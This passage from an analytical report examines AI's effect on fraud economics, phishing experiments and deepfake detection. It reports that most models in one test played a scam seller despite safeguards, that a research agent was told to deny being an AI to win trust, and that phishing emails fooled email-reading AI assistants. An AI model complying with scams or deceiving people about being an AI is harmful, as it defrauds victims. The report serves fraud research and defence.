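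*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) valued a spear phisher's time at $100 an hour. At that rate, a message that took 15 minutes to prepare cost $25, regardless of how many of the 112 recipients it went to. A method that took 127 minutes for all 112 comes to about $212, or $1.89 each. The paper treats the cost of gathering personal details as negligible for its fully automated method.

Tailoring costs money for every recipient, whether or not they reply, so the formula needs an extra term for it. At $1.89 each, tailoring 100,000 messages would cost $189,000, far more than the scam in the example could earn. Automation could therefore matter more for spear phishing than for mass email, even before counting any effect on click rates. Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* classed both spear phishing and the correspondence after a mass email as attacks that don't scale,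 because their cost rises in proportion to the number of people attacked. The cost still rises in proportion, but the amount per person is now tiny.

A tailored email often leads to an imitation website. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) measured the time and cost of having AI coding agents build one. No agent took more than 15 minutes, and the highest cost listed was $1.70, but many failed to produce a working site.

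In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) built phone agents from a language model that could speak and use a web browser. A successful scam cost less than $0.75 on average, ranging from $0.12 to $2.51 depending on the type. Bank transfers cost the most, mainly because the model had to read so much of the bank's website. These averages leave out the 64% of calls that failed. If failed calls cost as much as successful ones, the cost per success was about $2. The researchers played gullible victims themselves and did not test persuasion, so the success rate is a poor guide to real calls, but the costs are still informative.

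The newest figure is for text chat. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), who works for the security software company F-Secure, had ten language models run a scam in which a seller offers a free item online and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same model played both seller and buyer. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in total to run, or about 1.5 cents each. The buyer paid in 737 of them, so each successful scam cost about 2.5 cents. The success rate doesn't show how often people would pay, because the buyers were models instructed to want the item. The conversations were also short, with half of the successful ones over by the third turn. A scam that runs for weeks would cost more, but even at a hundred times the cost per conversation, it would come to only about $1.50.

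Safeguards on the models did little to raise these costs, because a scammer can choose a model that complies. One model refused in all 120 of its conversations and another stopped to warn the buyer in almost half, but the other eight played the seller nearly every time.

The table applies these costs to the plausible message in the example and keeps the number of payers the same.

| Cost of a conversation | Source | Profit |
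|---|---|---|
| $30 | assumed, human labour | −$41,440 |
| $2.51 | Fang and colleagues, most expensive type of call | $14,860 |
| $0.75 | Fang and colleagues, upper limit for the average call | $18,464 |
| $0.50 | assumed, software | $18,976 |
| $0.015 | Squire, text chat | $19,969 |

Nearly all the added profit comes from the first drop in cost. A further 33-fold drop, from $0.50 to $0.015, raises profit by only about 5%, so even cheaper models would hardly change it.

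Cheap conversation also reduces how much scammers lose to bad luck. Herley imagines a fraudster who spends $20 on each attempt and finds one victim per thousand attempts on average. There is a 37% chance that the first thousand attempts yield no victims, which would leave the fraudster $20,000 down and unable to tell whether to continue. At Squire's prices, the same thousand attempts cost $15.

The $30 starting point is the weakest part of the example, at least for large gangs. Squire cites a United Nations estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked people to work in online scams. If such a worker costs a gang $20 a day and handles 20 conversations, each conversation costs $1, and the example scam earns $17,952 without AI. AI would then add only about $2,000. By this reasoning, AI should help small groups that have to hire workers or do the work themselves more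 than it helps the compounds that use forced labour. In the evidence so far, though, the compounds seem to rely on chatbots more than the amateurs on criminal forums do.

### Was conversation ever the limit?

The argument against a large AI effect is that scammers never lacked scripts. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) notes that once a scam story works, scammers reuse it with small changes on other victims and in other regions, so they spend little effort inventing new ones. The takeover story that fooled Fideuram's chairman, for example, was at least eight years old.

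On this view, the hard part is getting the money out. Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, studied thieves who steal bank passwords. American banks can reverse a transfer that the customer didn't make, so the thief sends the money to a mule, a person who receives stolen money and passes it on, often unknowingly. The mule then sends it abroad by an irreversible method. In the paper's example, the thief moves $100 out of a victim's account, and the mule keeps $10 and forwards $90. When the bank takes back the $100, the mule loses the $90 that the thief received.

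Stolen passwords sold for about 5% or less of what the accounts held, which the paper explains by a shortage of money mules. Thieves already had more passwords than they could use, so a small fall in password theft wouldn't reduce fraud. *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?*, by the same authors, argues that passwords are far from the most important ingredient in the fraud. If that is also true of persuasion, making it cheaper won't increase losses much.

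In the worked example, if mules keep 10%, they take $2,000 of the $20,000, about 65 times what the conversations cost at Squire's prices. If cheap AI brings more gangs into the business, they will compete for the same mules, and the commission will probably rise.

The number of people who will pay a scammer is also limited. Suppose ten gangs use the same cheap software to contact the same 100,000 people, and the same 10 people pay $2,000 each. Each gang gets one payer and still makes nearly $2,000, so all ten stay in business. People receive ten times as many scam messages as they would from one gang, but total losses remain $20,000. Fraud attempts could therefore grow much faster than losses.

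The need for identities limits some scams more than others. Florêncio and Herley describe passwords as plentiful, and a scammer can copy a name from a website for free. But fake applicants in the North Korean scheme still need helpers and real people's records, and a language model can supply neither.

There are two good replies to the bottleneck argument. First, mules matter so much in Florêncio and Herley's analysis because banks reverse payments that customers didn't authorise. In authorised payment fraud, the bank often won't give the money back. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks behind Zelle, an American payment service. In 2023 these banks reimbursed 12% of customers who had been tricked into paying, and 38% of those whose money left without their consent. Scammers still need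 accounts that can't be traced to them, but they have less need for a mule to turn a reversible payment into a permanent one.

The second reply is that most of the staff in the division Gressel and colleagues described worked on the early conversations. A gang limited only by its access to bank accounts would have no reason to employ so many people to chat, so conversation was clearly a large cost there, even if it was not the only one.

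Cheaper conversation also weakens a defence Herley suggested, flooding scammers with fake victims to waste their time. Ten thousand such decoys would cost a scammer $300,000 at $30 a reply, but about $150 at Squire's prices. Satyam and colleagues instead model chatbot decoys that play along until the scammer reveals an account for receiving money, which the defenders then report. In their simulations, scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys make up a large enough share of the people scammers talk to. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but the approach, like payment controls, targets the step of receiving money, which AI hasn't made cheaper.

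### Evidence that could settle it

If talking to victims was the main limit on scams, we should see more victims, smaller typical losses and more scams in languages that fraudsters used to ignore. If the main limit was collecting the money, scam attempts should multiply while losses grow slowly, and money mules should become more expensive.

The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's reports show scams spreading into new languages. But losses to business email compromise barely grew while fraudsters used AI to write more of the emails, which fits the bottleneck view better. The average employment fraud loss rose, which doesn't fit a shift towards smaller thefts, although task scams account for much of the increase.

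Better evidence would come from inside the gangs. If AI lets the same number of staff bring in more money, the work of talking to victims was limiting the gangs' income. If gangs cut their chat staff and their income stays the same, something else is limiting it. Regular data on the commission that mules charge would also help, and police could collect it from the mules they arrest. The clearest test would be a country where banks make it much harder to open or rent an account while scammers keep their access to the same AI. A large fall in losses there would be strong evidence that fraudsters are shorter of places to send the money than of people to talk to.

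## Experiments with AI-written messages and AI conversation

Cheap AI conversation helps a scammer only if the software is about as convincing as the person it replaces. Commentators cite experiments comparing the two as evidence for three separate claims: that AI deceives as well as a skilled person, that it works better than generic spam, and that it increases fraud losses. There is good evidence that tailored AI messages work better than generic spam. Whether AI matches a skilled person depends on the task and the model, and none of these experiments measured losses.

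### Where the 54% click rate comes from

The most quoted figure, a click rate of 54%, comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 101 people at and around universities, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. After participants gave their affiliation and field of work, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups and sent each person a phishing email.

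The control group's email was adapted from real spam in the researchers' own inboxes. Email programs blocked the original, so the researchers toned it down until every program they tried accepted it. The final version mentioned a research seminar, which made it slightly targeted at students. Its click rate was 12%.

Human experts wrote one email offering research work and sent it to everyone in one group, and 54% clicked the link. For another group, software searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an individual email with no human help. The click rate was also 54%. When a person checked the software's work and could edit it, the rate was 56%. The editors changed the text of about half the emails, usually by only a word or two.

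With about 25 people in a group, 54% means 14 clicks, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The test could have missed a 20-point difference between the experts and the software in either direction. The experts also wrote one message for a whole group, while the software tailored each email, so the test doesn't show how AI tailoring compares with the work of a person who had researched every target.

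The click rates are a poor guide to real attacks because people who have signed up for emails related to their work are more likely to click than busy employees who aren't expecting them. The 12% rate is also a poor guide to ordinary spam because it represents about three clicks on one message.

The figures now circulate without that background. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report for the claim that AI-enabled phishing operations reach click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. The match with Heiding's numbers is probably not a coincidence. If the report took them from Heiding's test, they come from 101 volunteers, not from criminal operations. Heiding's team also published a journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), with the same click rates, so a "2026" figure may refer to emails that an AI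 system wrote in 2024.

### Tests on university staff

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), by Bethany and colleagues, describes a much larger test on about 9,000 employees of a public university. It covered lateral phishing, in which the attacker writes from an account inside the organisation. Emails written by language models did as well as those written by communications professionals, and in some cases better.

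This is stronger evidence than Heiding's that AI can match a professional, because luck matters less with thousands of recipients. But one of the most successful scenarios used a supervisor's account, and an employee who trusts the sender may hardly notice the wording. Equal results in that scenario may only show that both versions were good enough. The emails were also fixed templates, so the experiment didn't test messages tailored to each person.

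*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested tailored phishing emails in an experiment with 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular security training. The software searched the web for each recipient's email address, condensed the results into a profile, and wrote an email based on it. The comparison groups received a generic email written by a language model, a generic email based on the university's earlier training, or an email that a researcher had tailored by hand.

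| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The two generic emails did about equally well, so AI authorship alone made little difference. Tailoring did. The paper reports that it almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9% to 10.0%. (The 10.0% is a share of emails sent and the 3.9% a share of emails delivered. Counting delivered emails throughout gives the 10.4% in the table.)

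The near-tripling overstates the effect because the groups differed. The software could tailor emails only for employees with some public information online, while most of the generic emails went to employees with none. Those employees clicked less, perhaps because some seldom use their university mailbox. The team also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information, and just under 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, AI tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. This estimate is rough because the comparison group produced only about 34 clicks, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

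The same test is evidence against the claim that AI matches a skilled person. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, using the same kind of search results as the software, and got 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails. Given the small sample, the true rate is probably between 17% and 34%, well above the software's. Czybik and colleagues report that an earlier comparison, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), found click rates of up to 44% for emails by GPT-4 and up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques.

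Heiding's later test, in which AI did as well as humans, used a stronger commercial model. Czybik's team ran small models on its own computers, partly to protect employees' data and partly because a criminal might do the same to stay hidden. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models did. The researcher's lead over AI might therefore shrink or disappear with today's best models, but finding out would take a test in which both the researcher and the AI tailor every email.

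An advance warning probably lowered all the click rates. A week before the first phishing email, the university announced the exercise and told employees to delete anything suspicious. Czybik's team cites another study in which people without such a warning clicked more.

### When personal details help

More information about a person did not make the AI's emails more effective. Czybik's team divided the people who received tailored emails into three groups by the length of their profiles. The click rate was 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest. In the last group, generic emails did almost as well.

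The team found that the software tended to repeat the few facts in a short profile, but with a long one it paraphrased more and drifted from the person's actual work. This may explain the drop, though people with a large public presence may also be more used to approaches from strangers. These people also clicked slightly less on generic emails, although that difference could easily be chance.

A survey suggests that accurate details make phishing emails more persuasive. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working adults in the United States for their job title, their duties, a colleague's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants, who knew the emails were simulated, rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it.

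| Details available to the AI | Convincing (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace only | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus job duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus colleague and project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The clearest gain came at the most detailed level, where the odds of choosing to open the link were 2.3 times those at the least detailed level. Among people who chose not to open it, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28%, while more said they would delete it. If employees behaved the same way at work, security teams would receive fewer reports of the most carefully targeted attacks. It is uncertain whether they would, because the survey made people pick one action and did not let them choose to ignore the email.

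Two thirds of participants' comments on personalisation described it as convincing and one third as suspicious, usually because the email had got something wrong or was too vague. One participant who didn't write lesson plans received an email about them. Of the 62 comments that mentioned the medium, 58 gave it as a reason for doubt, because a real colleague would have called or used the company's chat service. A model given someone's job title may still lack information about how their office communicates.

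A difference in method helps explain the two studies' results. Francia's participants supplied the facts, so the facts were mostly right, while Czybik's software had to work out from search results which facts belonged to whom. An attacker who has read a victim's real messages is closer to the situation in Francia's study. But Francia's percentages can't be used as click rates, and the survey included no emails written by people, so it doesn't show whether AI writes such emails better than a human.

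In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used language models to write about 18,000 phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, and compared them with about 4,000 real phishing emails collected by an industry group. In automated scoring, the AI emails rated as more personal and believable. People in a separate user study rated them higher on all eight qualities measured and found them less suspicious.

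This supports the claim that AI beats generic phishing, but it is weak evidence about skilled human fraudsters, since most of the real emails weren't written by someone who had studied one target. The researchers sent none of the AI emails to the Instagram users, so the ratings don't show whether those users would have believed them. Each AI email mentioned between 17 and 50 names, places and organisations on average, but only one or two came from the person's own posts, and the model had made up most of the rest. The target could probably spot invented friends or events that a stranger could not.

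Tailoring phishing messages to their targets worked long before language models. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite an older study in which using information from social networks raised a phishing test's success rate from 16% to 72%, so AI has probably changed the cost of tailoring more than how well it works.

### A week of friendship

Romance scams and task scams depend on a relationship rather than a single click. Gressel and colleagues, who also interviewed scam-compound workers, ran an experiment in which 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were people. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent that the researchers had instructed to deny being an AI.

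By the end, the volunteers trusted the AI partner more. The difference was clear for emotional trust and overall trust (a gap that size would arise by chance less than 1% of the time), but weaker for how reliable the partner seemed. Volunteers also sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages, and several described it as a good listener.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 10 people (46%) agreed when the AI asked, and about 4 (18%) agreed when the human asked. With so few volunteers, one or two people choosing differently could have changed the result. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have found one more useful than the other.

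The human partners were a weak stand-in for professional scammers. They lacked months of practice and had no quotas to meet, and chatting was one of their work duties. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week and win more trust than a briefly trained person. It doesn't show that AI beats an experienced fraudster, or that strangers would talk to it without being told to. The researchers point out that many targets drop out in the first few messages, a stage the experiment skipped.

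### Asking for real money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger human opponents. In three of its four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing a political question by text with either an AI or a person. The AI was more persuasive than random members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion contest, elite debaters and professional canvassers. It beat the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, even though they had chosen the topics and researched them in advance.

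In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and talked for about ten minutes with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give any part of the bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

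The AI's effect was therefore just over three times the canvassers'. That multiple is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the two effects is more precise, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

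This is the best evidence that AI can surpass skilled people at getting others to part with money, but the situation differs from a scam. The charity was real, the money was a small bonus that participants had just received, and the AI had no false identity to maintain. A clerk who sends a company's money to a fake "finance director" acts out of a belief that the person has the right to request it, not out of generosity, and no experiment on donations tests whether AI can create that belief.

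In the opinion experiments, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it vanished. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied.

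A scammer posing as a person can't use most of that speed, because nobody types 294 words in a second. Gressel's agent waited before answering and kept its messages short, so a flood of information can't explain why volunteers trusted it. Its constant attention seems a more likely reason. An AI call-centre agent, an openly automated adviser or a scam posing as an official chatbot could use speed more freely.

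Hackenburg's team disabled copying and pasting, so the canvassers and debaters had to write every message from scratch, a handicap real scammers don't have. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers in their compound copied and pasted from scripts, and by 2025 compound workers were using chatbots every day. For these gangs, the relevant comparison is between an AI working alone and a worker who already uses one. Heiding's groups with and without a human editor come closest to testing that comparison, and their click rates were almost the same.

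Experiments on phone calls are much less advanced. Fang and colleagues' test of phone agents, for example, didn't measure persuasion. Results from text may not carry over to calls. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may be more or less persuasive in speech, although they cite research that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages. A cloned voice also works differently from a good argument, because it is meant to keep the listener from questioning who is calling.

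### Why experiments stop before the loss

To measure losses directly, researchers would have to trick people into handing over their own money. Participants who were asked for consent first would know about the trick and behave differently, but without consent the researchers would be committing the fraud they wanted to study. Giving the money back would not undo the fear of a parent who thought their child was in jail, or the shame of someone who had confided in a false friend.

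Ethics boards allow some deception. The board that reviewed Gressel's study accepted it because the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, the question could not be answered without deception, and the researchers would tell participants the truth at the end. Those terms ruled out asking for money, so the researchers used the app as a substitute. They also banned links and pictures from the chats and checked the messages twice a day for signs of distress.

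Similar limits shaped the other experiments. Czybik's team could send phishing emails to people who had not volunteered only because the university's staff council had approved the training, and it recorded only anonymous clicks. Francia's team chose a survey because a live test would have meant sending employees deceptive messages that named their real colleagues. Hackenburg's team gave participants the money first and let them donate it to a real charity.

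Losses are hard to calculate from click rates. On the fairer comparison in Czybik's test, 1,000 tailored emails would bring about 46 more clicks than 1,000 generic ones, an increase of about 80%. Losses would rise by the same proportion if the extra people who clicked were as likely as the others to go on to lose money. But they may be more cautious and stop at the next request. They could also be more valuable to the fraudster, since they clicked because the email seemed to come from somebody who knew their work. Click rates would be the same in both cases, and they don't show whether a bank would stop the payment.

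A company could get closer to an answer for business email compromise, because the money at risk is its own. With management's agreement, testers could send the accounts department a false payment request and have the payment system hold any transfer. They could then count attempted payments instead of clicks. The test would still deceive employees, so the company would have to promise, and keep its promise, not to punish anyone who approved the payment.

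## Automated detection: test scores and field results

Filters clearly keep a lot of crude fraud away from people. For example, mail programs blocked the ordinary spam that Heiding's team first chose as its control email. How well filters handle careful fraud is harder to establish, because many published scores come from detector sellers' own tests, and most figures from real use come from the companies whose products are being measured.

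### Mail filters and AI-written text

Mail filters can judge an email by its wording and by evidence that doesn't depend on wording, such as the sender's record and the links. Chen and colleagues tested only detection by wording, running five academic and five industrial phishing detectors on public collections of email written by people and by AI. Scores can range from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect sorting and 0 is no better than guessing. Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on the AI-written collections. The best academic detector fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, fell from 0.45 to 0.31.

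The collections differ in more than who wrote them, so AI authorship may not explain the whole fall. A more controlled comparison used the same instructions throughout and changed only the model that wrote the emails. Every detector's catch rate changed, though not always in the same direction. On one model's emails, the best academic detector caught 7.4% of the phishing and another caught 87.8%. Their overall scores were almost the same, about 0.20, so the second must also have flagged a lot of legitimate mail.

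The phishing messages that the best industrial detector missed were 23 to 41 percentage points less likely to contain urgent wording than those it caught, and they asked for logins less often. An executive impersonation that opens with a polite note about a confidential deal, without a link or login request, would give such a detector few signals.

Email filters in real use can draw on the sender's record, which AI doesn't improve. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. If both figures were right, up to 15 million a day could still have reached inboxes. The percentage covers advertising as well as fraud, so it is almost no guide to how well Gmail catches the few tailored emails sent to accounts departments.

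Some companies now let AI assistants read and act on email, and fraudsters can fool the assistants too. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 language models with ten sets of standing instructions on 2,000 synthetic emails. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they put efficiency first. Across all 11 models, the strictest instructions let through 7% of the phishing on average but also blocked 57% of the legitimate mail.

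Given a narrower instruction to check whether the sender's address and the links belonged to the same domain, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate mail. But it caught just 30.1% of the phishing in which the attacker owned a domain and used it for both the address and the links. It also blocked 72% of a separate set of legitimate emails that linked to another company's site, as emails with shared documents often do. The models Litvak tested are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, an assistant that sees only the email can't find out how recently a domain was registered, so Litvak recommends connecting it to outside records.

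### What a voice detector looks for

Developers train a voice detector on many recordings labelled real or synthetic. The detector then gives each new recording a score, and its operator chooses the threshold score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more synthetic recordings but also wrongly flags more real ones. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same percentage of synthetic recordings as it wrongly flags of real ones. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

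Most of the useful evidence that speech is synthetic is inaudible. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes how systems that build speech from a limited set of sound codes leave small rounding errors, while another type leaves faint repeating patterns in the high frequencies. Because these traces differ, a detector that works on one generator may fail on another, as Singh and colleagues found with three recent generators. They work for UncovAI, which makes a detector, and theirs came out best, so the ranking deserves less trust than the general pattern.

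A traditional phone line carries only sounds between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes the high-frequency traces, and compression then distorts the rest. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) describes detectors also losing accuracy on streaming platforms and messaging apps. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) compares 29 systems. One commercial detector had an equal error rate below 0.1% on two older benchmarks but 15.14% on a set with complex distortions.

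Newer compression methods may be worse for detectors. According to *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), AI-based compression sharply reduces the accuracy of detectors that cope well with other interference. It rebuilds the voice at the receiving end with the same sort of component that many speech generators use, so a genuine caller's voice can arrive with traces of synthetic speech.

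### Scores since 2024

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. They scored each detector on how reliably it ranked a fake above a genuine item, where guessing scores 0.5. Open-source detectors that had scored close to 1 on academic tests lost about half their score, and none exceeded 0.63. The best commercial detectors correctly classified 89% of the audio, 82% of the images and 78% of the video.

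The audio result may overstate how well the commercial products perform. When sources couldn't settle whether a clip was fake, the team labelled it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The material was unusually hard, since people mostly submitted items they couldn't judge for themselves.

Detectors have improved since then, though results vary a lot from test to test. In *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), teams had to tell real clips from fake ones in a set of 102,726 in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, including regional varieties. The fakes came from ten recent generators, and the organisers put real and fake clips alike through compression, noise, echo and other distortions. The best team had an equal error rate of 5.10%, compared with 42.6% for an older open-source detector that the organisers included as a baseline.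 Singh and colleagues cite an error rate of 0.82% for the older detector's design on a 2021 benchmark.

The highest scores come from Podonos, a company that publicly ranks voice detectors. In its October 2026 release, the top system classified 99.93% of 4,524 clips correctly, and 13 of the 28 systems reached at least 95%, up from two in May. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for the winner, Neural Defend, give the full table in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*.

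This is real progress, but on easy audio. The clips are clean and, as Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* acknowledges, all in English. The genuine ones come from three public collections that developers often use for training, so some detectors may have been trained on the same recordings. Most vendors run their own software and submit the answers, which Podonos scores against a private key. They see their scores before deciding whether to publish them. Podonos has also released phone-quality versions of the clips, but the October release had no results for them.

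Well-known products did much worse in the same table. Reality Defender wrongly flagged 53.7% of the genuine recordings it accepted, and Hive missed 30.5% of the fakes. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Results in this one test ranged from almost perfect to no better than guessing, so a buyer learns little from a general claim that "AI detection" works.

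In a test closer to a real bank call, Microsoft researchers Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025, *On Deepfake Voice Detection*) had 80 people role-play genuine and fraudulent calls to call-centre agents, using ten speech generators and at least 16 kinds of phone. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine callers, the best all-round detector caught between 76% and 88% of the synthetic voices, depending on how the audio reached the phone. Expanding the training data with fakes that had already passed through phone calls usually helped more than choosing a larger model. The generators date from 2025 or earlier, so the same detector might catch fewer fakes today.

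Evidence on video is thinner. Video detectors look for signs such as mouth movements that don't match the sound. Chandra and colleagues found that accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and manipulated faces, possibly because the detectors treat a whole video as either real or fake. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a later test in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors. Neither result comes from a live job interview, where the software would have to assess compressed webcam video of one person within minutes.

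### One cloned call in 100,000

Even an accurate detector can be nearly useless if cloned voices are rare. Suppose a bank receives 10 million calls and 100 of them use a cloned voice. A detector that catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real callers will find 90 of the clones, but it will also flag about 100,000 real callers. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand will be correct. If staff spend three minutes on each alarm, they will spend about 5,000 hours to find 90 clones.

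The share of alarms that are correct depends at least as much on the base rate of clones as on the detector. The table shows this share for a detector that catches 90% of clones.

| Cloned calls among those checked | Detector wrongly flags 1% | Detector wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |

The 0.1% column matches the false-alarm rate of the top-ranked detector in the Podonos test on clean audio, so it is optimistic for phone calls. At the 1% rate, about 1 in 91 of the calls checked must be a clone for half the alarms to be correct.

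A bank can get closer to that by checking fewer calls. Suppose it runs the detector only when something else looks risky, such as a large payment to a new account or a password change from an unfamiliar phone. If those signs pick out 10,000 of the 10 million calls, and half the clones are among them, the detector raises about 145 alarms, 45 of them correct. Staff could ring back all 145 customers in a working day. However, the bank would never check the 50 clones outside the risky group.

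The cost of a successful fraud also matters. If each alarm costs $5 to handle, screening every call costs about $500,000, or roughly $5,600 for each clone found. A private bank whose customers move millions might accept that cost, but keeping its staff alert through a thousand false alarms for every true one would probably be harder.

An alarm also shows only that a voice is synthetic, not that the caller is a fraudster. A genuine customer who has lost their speech may use a synthetic voice, while a fraudster who speaks in their own voice won't trigger an alarm. Detectors work only on calls they monitor. Fideuram's chairman first heard from the fraudsters over WhatsApp, which a bank's call-centre software can't monitor.

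### Warnings on the phone

Google's Scam Detection avoids some of these problems by analysing what the caller asks for instead of how the voice sounds. It runs on the phone itself. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who wants payment in gift cards to complete a delivery. The phone then makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning. This approach can work equally well against human and cloned voices. But Google's help page *Use Scam Detection* says that the feature is off by default and "not 100% accurate". People who turn it on are probably warier than average.

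Another feature warns people who open a banking app while sharing their screen with a caller, and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. The pause gives victims time to think, which the callers work hard to prevent. Google says a British pilot helped thousands of people end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. Its *Staying One Step Ahead* says Scam Detection is already helping "millions". These claims don't cover warnings that were wrong or ignored. Banks have the data to test the warning by comparing losses among customers whose phones show it with losses among similar customers whose phones don't.

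Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* cites a survey in which Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts in the previous week. Google commissioned the survey, and the two groups may differ in age, income and how scammers target them, so the gap doesn't measure how well the phones' scam filters work.

The most encouraging national figures come from South Korea. 박 (2026) reports in *보이스피싱 피해 10개월째 감소…피해액 43%↓*, on the news site ZDNet Korea, that phone-scam cases and losses had fallen for ten months in a row by September, with losses down 43%. The government credits emergency blocking of phone numbers and AI-based sharing of suspicious information. It introduced several measures together, so the figures can't be used to isolate the AI's contribution. Phone companies are adding more defenses. According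 to Edaily's *말투·목소리까지 분석해 보이스피싱 잡는다* (2026), the carrier KT launched a detector in November that analyses the caller's voice and manner of speaking along with the words.

### Checking the caller's number

Phone companies can authenticate a caller's number without judging whether the voice is real. In the American system, STIR/SHAKEN, the company where a call starts adds a digital signature indicating how sure it is that the caller may use the number, and the receiving company checks the signature. This makes it harder to display a bank's number falsely, but the signature can disappear when a call crosses older equipment, and a fraudster calling from their own number can pass. South Korean carriers face a similar difficulty. Kim (2026), in *Why Can’t Telco Stop ‘010’ Voice Phishing Calls?*, reports criticism of their failure to block scam calls from numbers with the 010 prefix, which ordinary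 mobile phones use.

Android's verified financial calls feature, announced in 2026, checks calls that seem to come from participating banks. The phone consults the bank's own app to find out whether the bank is really calling, according to Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave*. This should produce very few false alarms, because the bank knows whom it is calling. It doesn't protect a mother who gets a fake call saying her daughter has been arrested, because families have no such app.

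### Refusals, consent checks and watermarks

AI companies can also try to stop fraud before a message or voice is generated. Their models may refuse to write scam messages, though most of the models in Squire's tests did not. A model has no obvious reason to refuse when a scammer asks it to translate a polite business email.

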